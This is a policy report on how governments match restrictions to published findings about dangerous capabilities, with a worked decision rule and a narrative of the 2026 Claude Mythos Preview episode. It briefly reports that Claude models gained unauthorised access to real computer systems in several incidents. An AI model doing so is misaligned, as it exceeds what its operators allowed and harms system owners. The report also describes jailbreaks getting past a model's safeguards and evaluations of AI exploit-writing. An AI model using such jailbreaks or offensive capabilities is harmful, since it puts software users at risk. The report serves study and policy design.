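# How governments react to published findings about dangerous capabilities, and how responses can be matched to the evidence

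## From a published finding to a government decision

Governments sometimes restrict a technology because of what researchers have found out about it. The finding may be that an AI model can break into computer systems, that a laboratory can make a virus spread more easily, or that a new cipher is too strong for an intelligence agency to break. Officials must then decide whether to restrict the technology, stop funding it, warn the people at risk or do nothing, usually before anyone fully understands the finding.

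A capability finding is evidence that a system, technique or organism can do something that people did not know it could do. A vulnerability finding is evidence of a weakness that an attacker could exploit, for instance in a piece of software or in an AI model's safeguards. A vendor can usually repair a vulnerability, but officials can respond to a capability only by limiting who has access to it or strengthening whatever it threatens. A single piece of AI research often produces both kinds of finding. Evidence that a model is good at spotting software flaws is a capability finding, and each flaw it spots is a vulnerability finding about the software that contains it.

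*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early warning system that draws on interviews with 66 experts, says findings about dangerous AI capabilities come from developers' own test teams, evaluators under contract to them, independent security researchers and government testers. They can also come from other companies. In June 2026 US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other firms had got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, and the Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using it, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS. On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and on August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body,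 reported another from its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

In virology, the finder is typically an academic laboratory, often funded by a government grant, which gives officials leverage that they lack over a private AI company. A finder's interests may also bias its account of a flaw, since a developer has commercial reasons to call it minor and a competitor has reasons to call it serious.

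### Basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A model can lose this status without changing, as newer models surpass it. Most frontier models are hosted, meaning that customers send requests to computers the developer controls, but some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it.

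A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks work for a single request, while "universal" jailbreaks work for many kinds of request. CNAS argues that all models can in principle be jailbroken, because they learn when to refuse from examples and never generalise from them perfectly. Officials therefore learn little from hearing only that someone has found a jailbreak.

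An export control is a rule requiring permission to send goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or persons. Congress has authorised the US president to impose such controls for national security, foreign policy and economic reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* (2021). US law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), so a control can apply to sharing technology with a foreign colleague in the same office.

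Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The policy dispute concerns experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. The United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines "dangerous" gain-of-function research by seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, a changed range of hosts and resistance to treatment. The definition also requires that the work could have significant negative consequences for society.

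Dual use is the most ambiguous of these terms because people use it in two senses. In export law, a dual-use item has both civilian and military applications, while in science policy and AI safety the term usually covers anything that can do good or harm, whether or not it has a military use. In cybersecurity, the same action can do either. When Anthropic explained in July 2026 what its model Claude Fable 5 would refuse to do, it gave the example of scanning code for flaws, which a defender does to repair them and an attacker may do as a first step towards a break-in. The company sorted requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and said that in the high-risk dual use category, only the context of who is doing the work and with whose authorisation separates a legitimate request from a harmful one. Neither a model nor an official drafting a general rule can easily determine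 that context.

Vague definitions also cause practical problems, and many of the experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* raised the issue unprompted. Companies that are unsure what a definition covers may report everything to avoid liability, which overwhelms the officials who read the reports, or may withhold information they fear isn't legally protected.

### The five steps, with an invented case

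A finding and the government's response to it involve five steps. Someone makes the finding, it reaches officials, someone checks it, officials choose which power to use and how broadly to apply it, and the restriction ends or becomes permanent. An invented case makes it easier to see what can go wrong.

Suppose a university team discovers a jailbreak for a hosted frontier model. The team plants 20 flaws in a copy of the kind of software that small water utilities use to run their pumps. The jailbroken model finds 11 of them, and the best ordinary scanning program finds 3. For policy, the gap between the two matters more than either number alone. This gap is the uplift, meaning what a finding lets someone do beyond what available tools already allow. Anthropic grades jailbreaks on the same principle, and a jailbreak with no uplift gets the lowest rating whatever else is true of it.

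The team now has to report its finding to the developer, a government agency or the public. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposed a central office in the US government that would take reports from finders and pass them to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to act on them. The reasoning was that countermeasures arrive in time only if hostile actors don't know of the capability or can't get access to a system that has it. A private report preserves that time, which a public one may cut short. The proposal also identified reasons for finders to keep quiet: companies feared leaks of trade secrets, no government office clearly took voluntary reports, and a researcher could break the law merely by confirming certain results. The invented team tells the developer and a contact in a ministry, who leaves out the comparison with the scanning program and sends superiors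 a one-line summary, "AI model finds flaws in water systems".

Then comes the check. CNAS recommends that two US bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency, set up a standing process to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. An agency in a hurry might well skip the other models, and in this case they change the answer. Government testers repeat the experiment and the jailbroken model finds 10 flaws, so the report was honest. But a model with published weights, which anyone can download, finds 9. The uplift is one flaw in twenty, where the university team had measured eight. (Virologists have a harder time here, since repeating a dangerous experiment recreates the danger.)

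The check takes three weeks, but the minister wants to act within three days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evidence dilemma: acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

So the officials choose a power and a scope without the testers' result. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* lists, among other responses, ordering tests of similar models, using the new capability to find and fix weak points in infrastructure, pressing the developer to guard its model against theft, warning allied governments and imposing export controls. CNAS adds increasingly strict measures for the model itself, from fixing the jailbreak, through checking users' identity, to cutting off public access. Under pressure, though, officials are likely to use a power they already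 hold, and that power largely determines the scope. Export law applies by nationality and destination, while funding rules bind only those who take the money. For example, the United States Government now bars federal agencies from paying for dangerous gain-of-function research, but acknowledges that stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would require further legislation.

In the invented case, the officials use the power available to them, export law, to forbid the developer to give any foreign national access to the model. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 is a real precedent. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described it as an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

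Two weeks later the developer fixes the jailbreak. Nobody wrote an exit condition into the order, meaning a condition set in advance that ends or loosens a restriction, so the order stands until an official takes the trouble and the political risk of withdrawing it. Writing down an exit condition is not always enough. Under the US policy of July 2026, the ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research has no end date. For work that is only potentially dangerous, a suspension lasts until agencies have issued their own guidance, due within 180 days, and set up the review system that the policy describes. Only officials can meet that exit condition, so a laboratory cannot shorten the suspension by being careful.

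### Too large, too small, badly targeted

A response is too large when it imposes a greater burden than the evidence and the stakes justify, and too small when it leaves in place a serious risk that officials could reasonably have reduced. It is badly targeted when it restricts people or things that don't create the risk.

Political scientists call a response that is too large a policy overreaction and one that is too small a policy underreaction. In *Understanding Trump*, Moshe Maor describes both as a mismatch between a policy's costs and benefits, and between its ends and means. *Incomplete assessments*, a paper on the handling of Covid-19, applies the same idea to the intensity, timing and scope of a response. Even a severe restriction may be an underreaction if it arrives after a capability has spread, because it no longer prevents much. In *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*,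 Maor (2019) argues that elected leaders sometimes deliberately overreact to please voters or underreact to avoid blame, and that such policies can be effective.

Bad targeting has a different cause. Officials can seldom observe what people intend, so they regulate something visible that tends to accompany danger, such as a passport or the name of a virus. Schauer and Zeckhauser's *Regulation by generalization* traces unease about prohibiting an activity that is itself harmless, because it probably indicates a wrong, to Jeremy Bentham. Such proxies tend to cover some harmless cases and miss some dangerous ones. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen, which is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road but excludes some fifteen-year-olds who would drive responsibly and admits some older drivers who do not.

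The hypothetical export order is too large because it cuts off every foreign customer, and any foreign engineers at the developer who might have helped with the repair, over an uplift of one flaw in twenty. It is also badly targeted, since a criminal at home keeps full access, a criminal abroad downloads the other model, and nobody has warned the water utilities. Warning the utilities and setting a deadline for repairing the jailbreak would have been less disruptive and protected more. Merely asking the university to take down its paper would have been too small a response, and also badly targeted.

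Judging each case entirely on its merits, which Schauer calls particularistic decision-making, would in principle avoid the wrong results that a general rule produces in some cases. But everything then depends on the decision-maker's judgement, and when a finding is three days old, they have little to base it on.

### What AI, virology and cryptography have in common

In AI, cryptography and virology, much of what officials want to contain is knowledge, which spreads. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) likened AI to cryptography because both consist of algorithms, run on general-purpose hardware, have a very wide range of legitimate uses and can protect as well as harm. It suggested that the default controls on AI might therefore resemble those that governments had applied to cryptography, including export rules. Eight years later, the Commerce Department turned to export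 law. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) draws instead on virology, citing the 2011 dispute over experiments with H5N1 bird flu as a sign that severe public health hazards can lead to limits on publication.

Virology research also has both beneficial and harmful uses. In its 2026 policy, the United States Government accepts that some of this research will contribute to medical countermeasures, and asks for that benefit to be weighed against the harm.

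Officials also depend on outside experts to interpret findings, and those experts are often the people a restriction would affect. Under the 2026 policy, the scientist leading a project must first judge whether it counts as dangerous gain-of-function research and attest to the answer in writing. If it might, a review body of at least five people at the scientist's own institution helps to assess it before an independent national body makes a recommendation. The national body may audit up to a quarter of the attestations that report no concern. US rules on dual-use research have asked scientists whether they can "reasonably" anticipate a more infectious pathogen. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues that rules for AI training data on pathogens should leave less to local judgement, so that similar cases are treated the same way. Officials dealing with AI may depend on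 outside experts even more, because the developer can be the only party with both the expertise and full access to the model.

The comparison with viruses and ciphers is weaker for hosted AI models, which a developer can repair for every user at once or switch off. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and, as the German broadcaster DW reported, announced its return worldwide once the Commerce Department had lifted its controls. Nobody can do the same with a published paper on a virus or a cipher. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall published model weights either, because although hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, a determined user will find another. Suspending a hosted model also does not erase a jailbreak that people have already shared, or stop a rival from building something equally capable.

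Publication of a paper can't be undone, so any pressure on officials to intervene comes beforehand, while a journal can still withhold the text. But officials can order restrictions on access to a hosted model after its release and lift them if the finding proves minor, although customers will have lost weeks of use.

The fields also differ in what a person needs besides the knowledge. A cipher runs on an ordinary computer, whereas a virus experiment requires a laboratory, samples and trained staff. Advanced AI systems need a lot of computing power, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes controlling access to it, on the grounds that algorithms and data are too easy to copy.

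## How to judge whether a response fits the finding

Courts in many countries already have a test, called proportionality, for whether a government measure goes too far. The test began in Germany. *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008) traces its spread to Canada, South Africa, Israel, the European Union and the World Trade Organization, with the United States as a partial exception.

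The full proportionality test has four stages. A judge asks whether the government may pursue the aim at all, whether the measure has a rational connection to it, whether the measure limits a right more than the aim requires, and whether the benefit outweighs the loss to the right. A measure that fails at any stage is disproportionate. The EU's courts normally leave out the first stage. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) sets out the other three as requirements that a measure be suitable, necessary and balanced. The paper applies them to how much testing a regulator may demand of AI developers, but they also work for restrictions.

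The export order in the invented case does badly on these tests. A suitable measure has to reach a minimum level of effectiveness, and the order did little to stop criminals at home or abroad. A measure is necessary only if no less restrictive measure would work as well. Repairing the jailbreak would hinder criminals in every country without cutting off any customers, so the order is no longer justified once a repair exists. But the developer needed two weeks to make the repair, and during that time the order might still pass if its burden did not clearly outweigh its benefit.

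The legal test helps least with that last condition. Stone Sweet and Mathews stress that proportionality is a procedure and does not dictate correct answers. They also report opposing complaints that it lets judges defer too much to governments and that it lets judges take over policy. Mougan and colleagues call it an open challenge to weigh the information an evaluation provides against the burden it imposes. An official with three days to decide needs a cruder test that uses numbers.

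### A rule with numbers

American negligence law has had such a formula since 1947, when Judge Learned Hand wrote that liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of an injury multiplied by its size. According to Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, it remains the fundamental description of reasonable care in legal treatises. In this simple form, the formula takes for granted that the precaution would work and that the injury would not happen some other way. Neither is safe to assume when a government restricts a technology, so the rule needs two more terms. Officials should restrict when

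p·h·e·(1−s) > c

Here p is the probability that the finding is real, and h is the harm per day if it is. The restriction can stop a share e of that harm. Attackers could cause a share s anyway with other tools, so 1−s is the uplift as a fraction. The restriction causes a daily loss c, which includes losses to customers and to defenders who were using the technology for protection.

Suppose officials hear of a jailbreak and think there is a 10% chance it is real. All the figures here are invented. If it is real, attackers will do $50m of damage a day. Suspending the model would stop all the damage done with it, but attackers could still do half as much with other tools. The suspension therefore prevents 0.1 × $50m × 1 × 0.5 = $2.5m of expected harm a day and costs $10m, so officials should not order it. The table changes one or two of these terms at a time.

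| Invented case | p | e | s | Harm prevented per day | Cost per day | Restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed report | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | $2.5m | $10m | No |
| More credible report | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | $12.5m | $10m | Yes |
| Confirmed, but other tools do nearly as well | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | $5m | $10m | No |
| Confirmed, but the order misses most attackers | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | $7.5m | $10m | No |

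Better evidence reverses the answer in the second case. In the third case, the order would not be justified even if the finding were certain, because the suspension removes only a tenth of what attackers can do. The water-utility experiment also had an s of roughly 0.9, because a downloadable model did almost as well. Officials who ask only whether a finding is true will miss this. What other models could do was in dispute when the Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5. In the fourth case, the finding is real and the uplift is substantial, but the order is badly targeted because it reaches too few of the people who create the risk.

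Passing the test shows only that a restriction is better than doing nothing, and officials usually have other options. Suppose that warning the likely victims and limiting the riskiest kinds of request would stop 60% of the harm for $1m a day. With p at 0.5, these milder steps prevent $7.5m of harm, a net gain of $6.5m, while full suspension has a net gain of only $2.5m. Suspension prevents another $5m of harm but costs another $9m. The legal condition of necessity would not rule out suspension here, because it excludes a measure only when a gentler one is *equally* effective. The comparison therefore belongs to the balancing stage.

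All of these terms are hard to estimate. Severity scales, which rate how serious a finding is based on its features, can help with h and s, but c is open to dispute because the companies that bear the cost are the ones that report it. The rule also adds up money without considering who gains and who loses, whereas courts developed proportionality to protect rights that a government may not override just because the benefits are worth more. The rule is mainly useful for identifying which number people disagree about.

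### The value of checking first

If p is 0.1, waiting three days for testers to reproduce the jailbreak costs 3 × $2.5m = $7.5m in expected harm, while suspending the model for those three days costs $30m. Checking first is therefore much cheaper than restricting first. This would also be true of a longer check, because both costs rise by a fixed amount each day.

If the check confirms the finding, the suspension prevents $25m of harm a day at a cost of $10m, a net gain of $15m a day. The chance of that result is one in ten, so the check has an expected value of $1.5m for each day the danger would otherwise last. If the danger would last another month, officials could spend up to about $45m on testing before the cost exceeded the expected benefit.

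At p = 0.5, three days of waiting would cause $37.5m in expected harm, more than the $30m cost of a suspension. Officials should therefore suspend the model first, while the testers work, and lift the order if the testers find nothing. The test is worth even more in this case, because half the time it ends a restriction that achieves nothing. The dividing line is p = 0.4, where the expected harm from waiting equals the cost of a suspension.

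Testers can also work in stages. Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap tests that are informative when a model fails them. Their example is a set of three methods for measuring how well AI models find and exploit software flaws. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, points the model to the code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Success is only a weak sign of danger, so it calls for a follow-up with one of the other two methods, which are more realistic and more expensive. Testers could check a suspected jailbreak in the same sequence and have the first result well before the third day.

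### Catastrophic harm and the precautionary principle

The rule can justify a response even when a disaster is unlikely. If h is $50bn a day, e is still 1 and s is still 0.5, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the finding is real means $25m of preventable harm, enough to justify a suspension that costs $10m. At one in 100,000, the preventable harm is only $250,000, too little to justify it. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart after three days, so the answer depends on a guess. An average also understates what people will reasonably pay to avoid ruin, which is why they buy fire insurance for more than their expected loss.

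The precautionary principle is the best-known alternative. Its milder form, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, issued by a meeting of environmentalists in 1998, went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy in the US states, offers shifting the burden of proof as an alternative to managing harms after people have adopted a technology, and notes that the reports it analysed barely considered slowing or refusing AI.

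The burden of proof for a capability finding determines what officials assume until the evidence is in. If officials must prove danger, they treat the model as safe until they do. If the developer must prove safety, officials treat the model as dangerous in the meantime. A competitor could then get a model suspended by making an allegation that takes weeks to refute, but the developer, who has the best access to the evidence, would have every reason to produce it quickly.

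Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option carries risks, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids creating risk forbids every option. For example, suspending a model that finds software flaws also takes it away from defenders, so some flaws stay open for longer. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people feel losses more than forgone gains, and because they focus on a vivid outcome and forget how unlikely it is. Sunstein (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, proposes balancing costs against benefits instead.

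This objection is convincing against Wingspread but weak against Rio, which calls for cost-effective measures and is consistent with the decision rule that p need not be 1. Sunstein also accepts that it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of disaster. The disagreement is over how much extra weight to give a catastrophe. Giving it infinite weight does not help, because any probability above zero would then justify any restriction, and would also forbid any restriction that might hamper a defence against another catastrophe.

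The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how officials can apply the principle. They should begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, compare the costs of acting and of not acting, and consider less restrictive alternatives that protect equally well. A total ban may be disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others. The Commission gives health more weight than economic interests, which in the decision rule would mean counting each dollar of h as more than a dollar of c. It allows officials to place the burden of proof on a producer in particular cases but does not make this a general rule.

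The Commission also draws on a WTO agreement about food safety and animal and plant health. Under the agreement, a country may adopt a provisional measure when the evidence is insufficient, provided that it seeks the missing information and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. The Commission interprets "provisional" to mean that the measure's duration depends on the progress of knowledge, with no fixed end date. It also says that governments should not use tight budgets or political priorities to excuse long delays. Without the duty to investigate, a restriction could stay in place indefinitely because nobody had gathered the missing evidence.

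### Deciding early or deciding late

David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, described a problem that remains whatever weights are chosen. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but by then "control has become costly and slow", as he wrote in a 1980 passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. His example was the car, whose design and use would have been easy to change in 1908, when no one could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol.

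In the decision rule, p becomes clearer over time while e falls. This applies far more to published weights and methods than to hosted models. Once copies have spread, a restriction might stop 5% of the harm, so even with p at 1 and s at 0.5, it would prevent only $1.25m of harm a day.

The advice to check before restricting needs an exception for releases that cannot be reversed. Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights tomorrow, there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and a delay costs $10m a day. A three-day hold would cost $30m, but it would preserve a 10% chance of a restriction with a net gain of $15m a day. If the danger would last 100 days, that chance is worth $150m. Officials should therefore ask for the hold, although the same evidence would not justify suspending a hosted model for an hour. The argument supports a short delay for testing but does not support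 an open-ended one.

Collingridge doubted that officials could estimate probabilities for a new technology. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that Collingridge saw such choices as decisions under ignorance, where officials can't calculate expected gains. He advised them to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. Genus and Stirling list related remedies from his work, including keeping options open and making experts less dogmatic.

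Croy replies that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and that anyone as ignorant as Collingridge supposes cannot tell how much to spend on it, because the mistakes might turn out to be trivial. Croy argues that someone in complete ignorance might as well choose at random, but most real cases lie between ignorance and knowledge. This is true of most capability findings. Officials seldom know p, but in the example they need only decide whether it is above or below 0.4, and a day of testing may settle that. If it doesn't, Collingridge's advice is a sensible way to break the tie, particularly for hosted models, because adding a review date to a suspension takes little extra work.

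### Judging the decision afterwards

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski tested how this affects judgements about precautions with 76 Stanford students. One group decided whether a city should pay $100,000 a year for a bridge operator who could prevent a flood that would do $1m of damage. The expense is worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood exceeds 10%. The other students acted as jurors and heard nearly the same evidence, but were told that the city had declined to pay and a flood had followed. In the first group, 24% wanted the operator, while 57% of the jurors held the city liable. The judge had told some of the jurors to beware of hindsight and imagine other outcomes, but this made almost no difference.

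The students decided alone, without deliberating as a real jury would. Evidence for hindsight bias in general is also less consistent than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's original 1975 experiments. A 2021 attempt with 890 participants found the effect, but two more recent ones did not. In another experiment, reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants rated the actual outcome as about 61% likely in hindsight and 50% in foresight.

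Experts who advise governments have reason to worry about being judged in hindsight. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed about 300 people. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014. Bernstein et al. (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, see hindsight bias in the original verdict. Kamin and Rachlinski expect people who fear such judgements to spend more on precautions than the costs and benefits warrant. Officials who fear an inquiry may likewise impose too many restrictions.

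It is fair to judge officials by what they knew or could have found out at the time. This standard does not excuse an official who skipped a one-day test that would have shown s to be 0.9. Outcomes also matter. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, criticises courts for failing to consider systematically when an outcome is evidence of the earlier probability. A single bad result is weak evidence against an estimate of one in ten, but if officials give ten findings that estimate and six prove real, their estimates were too low.

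Reviewers can apply this standard only if they know the original estimates. When officials decide, they should therefore write down their values for p, h, e, s and c, their reasons, and the result that would change their minds. This record matters most after a restriction has worked, because the harm never happened and the restriction can look unnecessary.

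## How findings reach officials: Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The same day, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of the country's largest banks to warn them. Authorities elsewhere took up the matter over the following days, but many had no way to examine the model.

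### What Anthropic disclosed

One of the flaws had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Developers had repaired both before Anthropic described them.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), compares two models on the same task, turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. This comparison is better evidence of uplift than the old flaws that make good headlines. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview for an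 attack in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

Outsiders could check very little of this. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a document that do not reveal its contents. When the company later releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed. A hash proves that Anthropic had written a report by April 7, but not that the flaw in it was real or serious. For that, the company relied on reviewers it had hired, who gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports.

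Anthropic also restricted access to the model. Under Project Glasswing, eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, could use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could do the same. Anthropic offered up to $100m in usage credits and gave $4m to open-source security groups. It intended to give defenders a head start before other developers built similar models.

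In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then publishes after an agreed time. Glasswing applied this practice to a whole capability rather than a single flaw, but without an agreed time. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and said it hoped to release models of this class once it had better safeguards. Anthropic would therefore decide how long the defenders' head start lasted.

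### What the UK's testers found

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* was the first detailed public check by a government. In one of the two kinds of exercise the testers used, a model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level tasks of this kind. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of them.

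The second kind simulates an attack on a whole company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, in 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic already sold. That is a moderate improvement in steps, but the improvement matters more to an attacker who needs full control of the network, because a partial attack is of no use to them.

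The simulated network had no staff defending it and lacked common security tools, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The result was good evidence that the capability was real, but much weaker evidence about the harm it could do to the large banks that officials were most worried about, which are presumably well defended.

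The model also failed a second simulation, of an industrial site. Within weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts and the company network in six, as Shah (2026) reported in mid-May in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. An official still relying on the April result in May would have underestimated the model.

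### The warnings to banks

Anthropic discussed the model with US officials before announcing it. According to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a republished CNBC report, the company named two agencies, CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. Warnings about the systems that carry payments between banks helped get Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent involved, Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*.

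Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, held their meeting at the Treasury at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those they summoned. The head of JPMorgan Chase, the only bank among Anthropic's launch partners, could not attend. The other bank heads were hearing about a model their banks could not yet test. By April 13, Wall Street banks had begun testing it, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026).

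On April 10 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had announced the restriction as its own plan, but Hassett's account implied that it was partly an informal agreement with the government. His condition for ending the restriction was too vague for anyone to know when the company had met it.

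British officials moved almost as quickly. By April 12 the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, were in talks with the national cybersecurity agency, according to Reuters (2026). Ten days later a group convened by the Bank of England declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). On May 15, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), the three authorities issued a more worried joint statement. They said that current frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do, and that firms which had neglected basic security would become more exposed. They told firms to repair flaws faster, check their suppliers and prepare to recover from attacks. In a footnote, they added that the statement was not meant to introduce new expectations.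 The regulators also had no plans to regulate AI in finance, because the technology was changing so fast, according to *UK banks, sector supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate* (Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo, 2026).

The International Monetary Fund's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026), published on May 7, argued that a software flaw might become a financial crisis. Banks share operating systems, cloud providers and payment networks, so one flaw can expose many of them at once. Heavy losses from simultaneous attacks could leave banks short of funds, raise doubts about their solvency and force them to sell assets cheaply. The IMF noted that banks had some protection, because few people had access to such models and the specialised software that banks keep private is harder to attack than open-source code. But it expected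 both protections to erode, and thought that temporary containment was unlikely to replace lasting defences. It therefore put most weight on limiting how far an intrusion can spread and on recovering quickly. In the decision rule, these measures reduce h, the harm if the danger is real, whichever model an attacker uses.

### Who could use the model, and who only heard about it

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the G20 countries. In a speech on April 15, he recalled waking up to the news, he thought on the previous Friday, three days after the announcement. He said Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". The company later agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief the board's members on the flaws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the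 Financial Stability Board*.

Many authorities wanted access to the model itself. On April 21, Koranyi reported in *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos* that Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, had called for all institutions to have it, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse. A week later the bank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, said that German banks understood the threat but could not "test which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying". He wanted European governments to ask the United States for access, according to Canepa's *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026). In the last week of May, the European Central Bank summoned the banks it supervises to discuss the model, which the ECB itself could not use, according to ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026).

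The lack of access mattered less for shared software than the complaints suggest. When Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux repair a flaw, a bank in Frankfurt can install the repair as easily as a bank in New York. Theurer's point is stronger for software that a bank has written for itself, because no Glasswing partner will search it, and a briefing doesn't solve that problem. But each new user given access also increases the risk that the model will leak or reach people who would misuse it.

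Parts of the US government also lacked access. Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic’s Mythos model* reported that the Treasury was still asking for it a week after the meeting. The Fed, which had helped to raise the alarm, still lacked access on July 15. Its new chair, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate that the Fed did not decide who got access and had been asking for it for itself and others. By then Anthropic had given access to more than 150 additional organisations in 15 countries. Commercial partners had got the model months before the Fed, one of the most important institutions in the financial system. This suggests that nobody had ranked the defenders by how much damage an attack on them would do.

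In October Anthropic replaced the Glasswing list with a programme of three access levels that security professionals could apply to.

### The executive order of June 2

The White House dropped a draft executive order on AI on May 21, and President Trump signed an order on June 2. The signed order concerned "covered frontier models" and provided for classified benchmarks, which are tests the government keeps secret. Developers could choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order also provided for a vulnerability clearinghouse, disclaimed any power to license models, and required a framework for cooperation by August 1.

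Keeping tests secret makes it harder for developers to train models to pass them and avoids giving attackers a list of useful tasks. But a developer that disputes a result may be unable to see what went wrong, and foreign regulators can't repeat the test. The AI Security Institute published its scores and the limits of its simulations, so people outside the British government could see that the results did not apply to well-defended networks.

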